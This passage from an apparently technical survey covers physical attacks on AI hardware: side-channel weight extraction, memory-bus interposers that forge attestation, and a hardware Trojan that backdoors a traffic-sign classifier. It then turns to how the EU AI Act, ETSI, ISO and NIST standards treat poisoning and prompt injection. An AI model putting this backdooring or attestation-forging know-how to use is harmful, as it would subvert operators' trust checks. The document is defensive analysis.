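*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic traces to recover the design of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. The attack required physical access to the device, a probe close to the chip, measuring equipment and the ability to run the attacker's own test networks on the same kind of chip. It identified settings such as each layer's type and size with 99.91% accuracy, but did not recover the weights.

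The method works through the network one layer at a time, running candidate layers on the chip and keeping the one whose trace best matches the target's. If each of 50 layers had 100 possible settings, there would be 100⁵⁰ possible networks to test, but testing layer by layer takes at most 5,000 comparisons. But an error in an early layer could cause errors in later ones, so the method's high accuracy at each step is important.

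Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) went further in *BarraCUDA* and recovered weights from image networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers used in robots and cameras. A GPU computes each output as a series of partial sums, each involving only one or a few new weights, so attackers can solve for a few weights at a time, as in the example with 3 and 5.

Both attacks violate confidentiality. Limiting queries does not stop them, because the attacker owns the device, and neither does encrypting the stored weights, because the chip must decrypt them to use them. A designer can add random delays or split each secret value into random parts, but these measures slow the chip or increase its area. Some side channels need no probe. Lin and colleagues note in their review of GPU attacks that programs have learned model parameters and other secrets through the way GPUs share internal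 resources.

### Devices on the memory bus

Trusted execution environments encrypt data before sending it from the processor to main memory, so someone who taps the memory bus, which connects the two, should see only scrambled data. Three attacks from 2025 showed that this encryption is weaker than many customers probably assumed. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

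The server versions of these environments give up some security for speed. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is also the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and use the patterns to work out secrets. The encryption also does not reliably detect when someone replays old data.

*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an active interposer that behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses to locations the attacker controls. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describe passive interposers that record the encrypted traffic.

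| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Environments affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and alters protected data on Intel, defeats attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracts an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts attestation keys and forges reports |

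An attacker can recover an attestation key from very little leaked information because of the way these signatures work. To sign a message with hash h, the chip chooses a secret one-time number k and calculates a signature (r, s) using its private key d. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can find the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The values r and s are in the signature, and n is a public constant. The attacker therefore only has to recognise the traces of one small number in the encrypted traffic to be able to sign any report the real chip could have signed.

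TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without extracting a key from a GPU. The customer relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU belongs to the same protected machine. A cheating operator could forge the processor's report and pair it with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. The road-sign supplier would see two valid signatures and release the key to its weights, and the operator could decrypt the weights on an unprotected computer.

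### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside the threat model of their products, and NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks on its confidential GPUs. The makers have consistently taken this position because encryption that never repeats and detects replayed data needs extra memory and time for every access. Early versions of SGX had stronger protection of this kind, but only for the small protected area described earlier, while current servers protect hundreds of gigabytes.

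For a rented cloud, excluding physical attacks is reasonable for outsiders but much less so for the provider, which can open its own servers at any time. A large provider would risk its whole business by cheating, so its customers may still be fairly safe, but they are then relying on its reputation and physical security as well as on the chip.

Forged attestation makes physical security at a single data center less useful, because the attacker does not need access to the machine that the customer meant to use. The attacker can forge a report with a key extracted from any chip that the customer's software accepts, including one bought second-hand and attacked at home. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips that a particular provider has registered as its own. They would then need to trust the provider's list, but a key from an unregistered chip would no longer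 work.

Excluding physical attacks makes no sense for a car, because the owner has the chip. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reports that a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, unlocked 80 gigabytes of memory on a card that NVIDIA built as a weaker version of its A100. The attack did not steal a model, but it shows that an owner with time and a motive may be able to bypass limits the maker built into a product.

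Every car also contains the same weights, so a competitor who extracts them from one car has the classifier for the whole fleet. The supplier should choose a chip designed to resist physical attacks, ask for evidence of how much effort an attack takes, and assume that a determined competitor may eventually succeed. It can also keep its most valuable models on its own servers.

### Backdoors in the circuits

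An attacker can hide a change in a chip's design, called a hardware Trojan, that makes the chip misbehave from the day it leaves the factory. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put one into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and used it to attack a traffic-sign classifier.

The Trojan stays inactive until the accelerator runs the target model. It then replaces 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) as they enter the accelerator. The altered classifier classifies ordinary signs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. The weights in memory remain unchanged, so hashes, signatures and software that scans models for backdoors do not detect the change. The attacker can load the replacement weights after manufacture, so whoever alters the circuit does not need to know the victim's model in advance.

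The attack violates integrity and requires access that is hard to get. The attacker must be able to change the design at the company that created it, at an outside supplier of circuit designs or in the factory, and later supply the replacement weights. The researchers added the Trojan themselves, so the product as sold has no flaw for its maker to repair.

The Trojan made the circuit only 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Finding such a change in a finished chip usually means removing the chip's layers one by one, photographing them and comparing the pictures with a trusted design. Modern accelerators contain billions of transistors, and the buyer seldom has the design. The inspection also destroys the chip, so buyers can examine only a sample. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, an inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the alteration.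 Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either, because the Trojan activates only for a particular model and the backdoor only for a particular trigger.

ETSI's 2022 report on hardware reviews the use of machine learning to detect Trojans and counterfeit chips. Such a classifier needs examples to learn from, but nobody has a large collection of real Trojans from hostile factories. Training on Trojans that researchers invented may do little to help it detect real ones.

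A buyer can instead check the results. In Tramèr and Boneh's method, a protected processor tests the GPU's matrix products. This should detect the Trojan, because a product calculated with 30 altered weights would almost certainly fail the test. The buyer must then trust the processor, which some other factory made. A carmaker could also run sample pictures on accelerators from two makers and compare the outputs, but this would reveal the backdoor only if a picture contained the trigger.

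### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Researchers carried out the attacks in this section on machines they owned or rented, apart from the unlocked NVIDIA card. None of their papers describes a real victim. Criminals who want a company's weights can usually try stolen passwords and misconfigured servers first, which are cheaper and need less skill. Organisations should therefore secure their accounts before defending against interposers.

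The absence of known victims is weaker evidence that an attack has not been used when the attack is hard to detect. A GPU that crashes every hour attracts attention, but a triple flip looks like a successful repair and a forged attestation report looks exactly like a real one. The skill an attack requires can also fall quickly once its code is public. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, after which anyone could adapt it. Software attacks are the more urgent concern for operators of shared GPUs because a customer can launch them from anywhere, whereas a memory-bus attack requires someone to open a machine and a Trojan requires an accomplice in the supply chain.

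### The signatures beneath the root of trust

Secure boot and attestation both depend on public-key signatures. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could sign malicious firmware or forge attestation reports without physical access to the chip.

The security of RSA, one of the most widely used signature methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In a toy version, a maker chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, with the checking exponent 3. It uses the primes to calculate the secret signing exponent, 7. To sign the number 2, it computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. A chip checks the signature by computing 29³ = 24,389 and confirming that division by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can also calculate the secret exponent. Real keys use numbers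 hundreds of digits long, which are much harder to factor. Other signature methods rely on different mathematical problems, but an efficient solution to those problems would be just as damaging.

A weakness in these signatures would be harder to fix in a chip than on a website, where the operator can install new software in an afternoon. A chip's first boot code is permanent, and the public key it uses, or the hash of that key, usually is too. If the code can check only RSA signatures, no update can add support for another method. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, so a chip chosen today has to withstand advances in mathematics, quantum computing and AI until about 2041.

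Some chip makers have begun to adopt post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In 2022, Infineon introduced the OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672, a security chip that protects its firmware updates with XMSS, a hash-based signature method. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that other chips can include. Its second version adds circuits for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method that NIST standardised in 2024.

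Hash-based signatures suit firmware because they rely on few mathematical assumptions. To sign a single bit, the maker picks two secret numbers, a and b, and publishes their hashes, H(a) and H(b). It later reveals a to sign a 0, or b to sign a 1, and the chip hashes the revealed number and compares the result with the published hash. A forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash, and measured boot already relies on that being infeasible. Each pair of secrets is safe for only one signature, so XMSS combines many such keys into one public key, and the maker must track which ones it has used. Tracking them is practical for a company that signs a few updates a month, but not for a chip that may sign thousands of attestation reports a day.

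ML-DSA has no such limit, but its signatures are large. At its highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. This hardly matters on a server, but it can be a problem for boot code with only a few kilobytes of memory. ML-DSA is also newer, so mathematicians have had less time to look for flaws in it. A cautious maker can require two valid signatures on each update, one conventional and one post-quantum, so that a forger has to break both methods.

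Post-quantum signatures would not stop the physical attacks described above. A forger with an interposer extracts the signing key instead of calculating it, so the strength of the algorithm makes no difference. The keys that GPUBreach read from another program's memory belonged to cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography.

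## What AI security standards require

Whether a company has to defend against poisoning, extraction or a forged attestation report depends on the kind of document that mentions the attack. European documents range from descriptions of attacks, which impose no requirements, to laws enforced with fines.

### From technical report to law

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
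| Technical report | An ETSI committee | Describes a subject | ETSI's *Problem Statement*, with its nine lifecycle stages |
| Technical specification | An ETSI committee | Sets requirements that companies may choose to follow | ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms |
| European standard (EN) | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, with a vote of national standards bodies | Also replaces conflicting national standards | EN 304 223, on AI security |
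| Harmonised standard | The same three bodies, at the European Commission's request | Gives a legal presumption of compliance once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal | EN 18286, on quality management |
| Law | The European Parliament and the Council | Binds everyone it covers | The AI Act |

CEN covers most industries and CENELEC covers electrical engineering. They work on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21.

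A "shall" in a European standard binds only a company that claims to follow the standard or has agreed to by contract. Even harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A company that uses another method must prove that its method is good enough.

### EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the European standard that deals most directly with attacks on machine learning systems. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard covers systems that companies deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research.

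techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK government's code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The final text still contains a sentence about what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers. ETSI first published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles and 72 trackable items in that version, and the European standard has the same numbers. The main change was in status, because national standards organisations had voted to approve it, as SecurityWorldMarket reported in *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

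| Phase | Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Train staff in AI security according to their roles |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Assess risks before building, and give the system only the permissions it needs |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Analyse threats, and tell operators about any that remain unsolved |
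| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Where human oversight is a safeguard, build and maintain the technical means for it |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Keep an inventory, control versions, and check data and inputs |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Control access, protect APIs, and prepare for incidents and recovery |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Justify the use of poorly documented components, and re-test released models before using them |
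| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Keep an audit trail, record the sources of public data, and publish hashes |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Complete a security assessment before release |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Explain how the system uses their data and where it may fail |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates | Supply security patches, and plan for systems that cannot receive them |
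| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Log the actions of the system and its users |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete them securely, with the data custodians involved |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. In all, 49 provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

The end-of-life phase is not among the nine stages in ETSI's earlier report, which end with updates. Under its two provisions, a company that transfers a model or its training data to someone else must securely dispose of its own copies, and a company that retires a system must delete "applicable data and configuration details". The second provision does not name the weights, though they presumably count as data. It is also hard to apply to the road-sign classifier, because the supplier can wipe its own servers but cannot delete the weights from a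 car in a scrapyard. Encrypting the weights for a particular chip, as ETSI recommends for edge devices, would protect them better.

ETSI's definition of "affected entities" looks like a drafting mistake. It covers people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", yet ETSI asks companies to support them after a security incident. ETSI probably means people who do not use the system but may suffer from its errors, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.

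### Provisions against four kinds of attack

| Attack | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Check data and inputs, and record where public training data came from | Analyse logs for signs of poisoning |
| Extraction | Protect APIs, for example by limiting the rate of queries, and protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk | Test whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its data |
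| Evasion | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Use independent security testers |
| Tampering | Track, authenticate and control versions of assets, and publish hashes of shared model components | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

The requirements for tampering are the most concrete, but publishing a hash is weaker than signing a model. If an attacker breaks into the publisher's website and replaces both the model file and the hash beside it, the two will still match. A hash helps only if the recipient gets it through a channel the attacker does not control, whereas a signature depends on a key that need not be on the website.

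Limiting the rate of queries would slow an attacker with one account, but it would do less against the distillers Anthropic described, who spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Testing what the outputs reveal is a more direct check, but it is only recommended.

The re-testing rules also leave a gap for models that change after testing. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends treating a major update as a new version. It does not define "major" or mention compression or compilation, either of which can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the original model. The supplier could test the full-precision classifier, ship a 4-bit version and reasonably believe it had followed the standard.

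### Infrastructure and hardware

Principle 6 requires companies to control access to APIs, models, data and processing pipelines. Developers must also keep separate environments for development and tuning, and restrict non-public training data to those environments and the training environment. Companies must publish a vulnerability reporting policy and test their incident and recovery plans. The principle recommends, but does not require, that their contracts with cloud providers support these requirements.

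None of the 72 provisions mentions accelerators, memory errors, trusted execution environments or attestation. A developer could plausibly satisfy Principle 6 on a shared workstation GPU with error correction off, which are the conditions GPUHammer needs. Some general provisions could still apply. Companies must assess the AI security risks of any external component, and an auditor might count a GPU as one. Restoring a known good state would repair a weight that Rowhammer had changed, if someone noticed the change.

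ETSI leaves hardware to its platform specification, so the European standard keeps the chip in the trusted base, as the taxonomies do.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults that happen without an attacker. The fifth requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems:

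- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data set
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

These terms came from research taxonomies, but a court or market authority may now have to decide what they cover. "Model poisoning" is likely to cause confusion because it has three meanings. ETSI uses it for swapping a deployed model, NIST for tampering with weights, and the Act for cases where a company downloads a backdoored model and trains it further. Swapping the finished model afterwards is not "model poisoning" under the Act, but the general duty of resilience still applies because the swap alters the system's outputs.

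The general duty is also the best basis for covering attacks that the list leaves out, such as prompt injection, energy-latency attacks and a backdoor added by a compiler. The mislabelling clerk is a harder case because the clerk has permission to label the pictures and so is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". But nobody authorised false labels, and the Act's description of data poisoning does not depend on who manipulates the data, so a provider would be unwise to assume that the Act does not cover the clerk.

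Article 15 does not apply directly to the road-sign classifier because cars fall under EU vehicle-approval law. The Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when making further rules under that law. A program that screens job applications is a clearer example of a high-risk system.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

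### The draft standard for Article 15

Article 15 does not specify how much resilience is "appropriate". JTC 21 is drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to help answer that question. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the current draft, repeats the Act's list of attacks and gives five sets of measures for most of them, matching the Act's five verbs. To deal with data poisoning in a recruitment program, for example, a company might restrict who can edit training records (prevent), look for unusual patterns in the data (detect), suspend the model (respond), retrain it on clean data (resolve), and have a person review rejections (control).

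A separate clause on testing covers tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers), assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The company must also document the threats, risks, measures and tests.

Some of the draft's definitions overlap. CEN-CENELEC extends data poisoning to data that a model retrieves during use, so a planted web page that gives instructions to an assistant could be both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Model evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would include a triggered backdoor. The definition of "adversarial example" is narrower because it requires a small change to the input. The man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences evaded the face recognition service, but his pictures may not meet this definition.

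The draft excludes conventional security for the underlying computers. This makes Rowhammer hard to categorize, because the attack on the memory is conventional but its effect, a ruined classifier, is specific to machine learning. A provider would need other standards to deal with the memory attack itself.

The latest recorded step for prEN 18282 is the public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), the record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists the enquiry as opening on 7 May 2026 and closing on 6 July. The text is still a draft at that stage, so following it gives no legal presumption of compliance with Article 15.

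Work on the quality management standard has moved faster. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider organises its work. A company with a sound system for approving training data is probably less likely to release a poisoned model, but its certificate would not show that anyone had tested the model for poisoning.

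EN 304 223 is a European standard, but ETSI produced it, and the Commission addressed its 2023 request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. A provider can use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but following it does not give the presumption of conformity with the Act that a standard cited in the Official Journal would give.

### ISO/IEC 27090

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary international standards. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date of their standard on threats to AI systems. The standard offers information and guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

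According to a commentary on the specialist website ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing how the attack works, how it could affect an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to lifecycle stages and assets, and another covers federated learning.

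The commentary criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. Threat taxonomies normally focus on attackers, so neglecting accidents and design flaws is less serious than neglecting insiders, who have the easiest access to data and weights. A contractor who hides pictures in a model's weights is a threat even to a company with perfect outer defences.

### NIST's overlays and profile

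NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as limiting each user's access to what they need. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular technology or use.

NIST is writing overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that the project was renamed on 20 October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project still covers the same subject. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find useful.

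The most detailed text is the outline for predictive models that NIST (2026) circulated in January. It assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems, then adds advice specific to AI. For example, it suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. One of its two example systems screens job applications and learns from later hiring decisions, so an applicant's data could be used in future training.

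Each sample control has identifiers from NIST's attack taxonomy so that a user can find a defence against a given attack, but the links still need work. The monitoring control mentions poisoning and evasion, but its only identifier, NISTAML.031, stands for model extraction. The only identifier on the denial-of-service control also stands for model extraction.

NIST lists further controls it may include, including checking that components are authentic, isolating processes and controlling the power supply's voltage. The outline does not yet explain how to apply them to AI. Authenticity checks could keep out counterfeit accelerators, but they would not reveal a Trojan put in the design by a supplier to the real manufacturer.

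NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is more general than the overlays. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes for a whole organisation, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the overlays as complementing the profile with guidance on implementation. A manager can use the profile to decide what the organisation should achieve, and an engineer can use the overlays to choose controls.

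### Poisoned training data in each document

| Document | Where it addresses poisoned data | What it asks for | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 15(5) | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack, where appropriate | Law, but the duty does not yet apply |
| prEN 18282 | Clauses 10.1 and 11.4 | Five sets of measures, and tests of resistance to poisoning | Draft |
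| EN 304 223 | Provisions 5.2.1-4.1 and 5.2.4-2, with advice in 5.1.3-1 and 5.4.2-2 | Checks on data, records of public sources, threat modelling and log analysis | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Clause 6, on types of compromise | Advice on consequences, detection and mitigation | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST's predictive AI outline | Control SI-04(02) | Automated monitoring that identifies attempts to poison the model | Discussion draft |

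Suppose the road-sign supplier follows EN 304 223 and trains on a public picture collection and its own photographs, which the outside firm labels. It must record how it obtained the public pictures, where they came from and how it used them. ETSI also recommends recording each web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a domain changed hands in March and began to serve poisoned pictures, the supplier can find out whether it downloaded its pictures from that domain before or after the change.

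This record does not help detect the clerk's false labels, because the labels are not public data. The supplier must rely on the broader duties to check its data and to assess outside providers. It could meet both by having a second person label a random sample. If the clerk mislabelled 2% of the pictures and the supplier re-labelled 200 at random, the sample would contain at least one false label 98% of the time. If the clerk mislabelled 0.1%, the chance would be only 18%. ETSI requires the checks but does not say how large a sample must be, so two suppliers could both comply with very different chances of catching the clerk.

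ETSI explains its record-keeping rule by saying that discovery is likely to come "after training (if at all)", so the rule mainly helps with investigation and repair.

### Slow drafting

The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The first citation came almost three years and five months later, and the cybersecurity standard took nearly three years to reach public enquiry. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. NIST has also missed its targets for publishing a draft overlay, which were first late 2025 and then the quarter ending in June 2026. In October, its project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline.

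ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* says ISO is slow because many participants have to agree, which also makes the result more widely acceptable. ETSI took eight months to turn its specification into a European standard, which shows that the last steps can be quick when much of the text already exists. ETSI might not have been as fast if its standard had carried legal weight, since companies have more reason to dispute wording that affects their liability.

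In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and states that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But when a standard skips the vote, the committee addresses comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. If prEN 18282 skips it, the standard might be published with a serious error in its poisoning tests even if a security researcher found the error during the enquiry. The argument for accepting that risk is weaker than it was in 2025 because the Act's duties have been postponed to December 2027.

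### Closed committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objects that CEN and CENELEC write standards with legal effect but do not publish minutes or lists of participants, and that confidentiality rules bind participants. *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), an official reply from January 2025, states that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that every participant must respect.

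The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In September 2025, the Ombudsman announced an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). In its defence, the Commission said it was not responsible for drafting the standards (MLex, *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*). On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency, though she cannot force it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

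The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to cite them, although, as it points out, it does not draft them. Since a standard gains legal effect only through citation, the Commission could require published minutes and lists of participants in its next request. Some public-interest groups already have access. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports on the committee's progress in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This rebuts the charge that only companies take part, but outsiders still cannot see who argued for a particular rule.

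Publishing the reasons for a decision matters most for security when a committee sets acceptance criteria, because a company that expects to sell a system has an interest in a test its system can pass. Published reasons would help outside researchers tell a realistic threshold from one that suits vendors. Price is also an obstacle, since national bodies sell the full text of prEN 18282, although ETSI's standard is free to download.

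### Requirements that are hard to test

An auditor can easily check whether a developer has published a hash, but it is much harder to check whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as ETSI requires. Probably no large neural network meets that requirement if it is taken literally, so the auditor has to accept some lower level of resistance, which the standard does not specify.

Even a numerical limit would require a lot of testing. Suppose a standard required that prompt injections succeed less than 0.5% of the time. If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can claim this with 95% confidence only when

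(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 600 attempts without a single success. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

ETSI has a separate specification on how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no measure can remove every risk. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, it lets providers use an alternative if they justify the choice in their documentation. A fixed technical threshold might be out of date within a year, but flexibility leaves the provider and whoever reviews its documents to decide which measures are adequate. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 will therefore matter more than its list of threats, which other documents already cover well.

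### Measuring the effect on incidents

It is too early to tell whether these documents reduce attacks. National bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223. ISO/IEC 27090 and the citation of EN 18286 both date from October, and prEN 18282 and the NIST overlays are still drafts.

Comparing raw incident counts would also mislead, because companies that follow the standards keep better logs. Suppose a company that follows EN 304 223 suffers 10 attacks and detects 60% of them, while a similar company that ignores it suffers 20 and detects 10%. The first reports six incidents and the second reports two, although the first suffered half as many attacks. Companies that adopt a standard early may also already have larger security teams. A fairer study would have independent testers run the same attacks against comparable companies before and after adoption, and record how many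 attacks succeeded and how long each company took to notice them.
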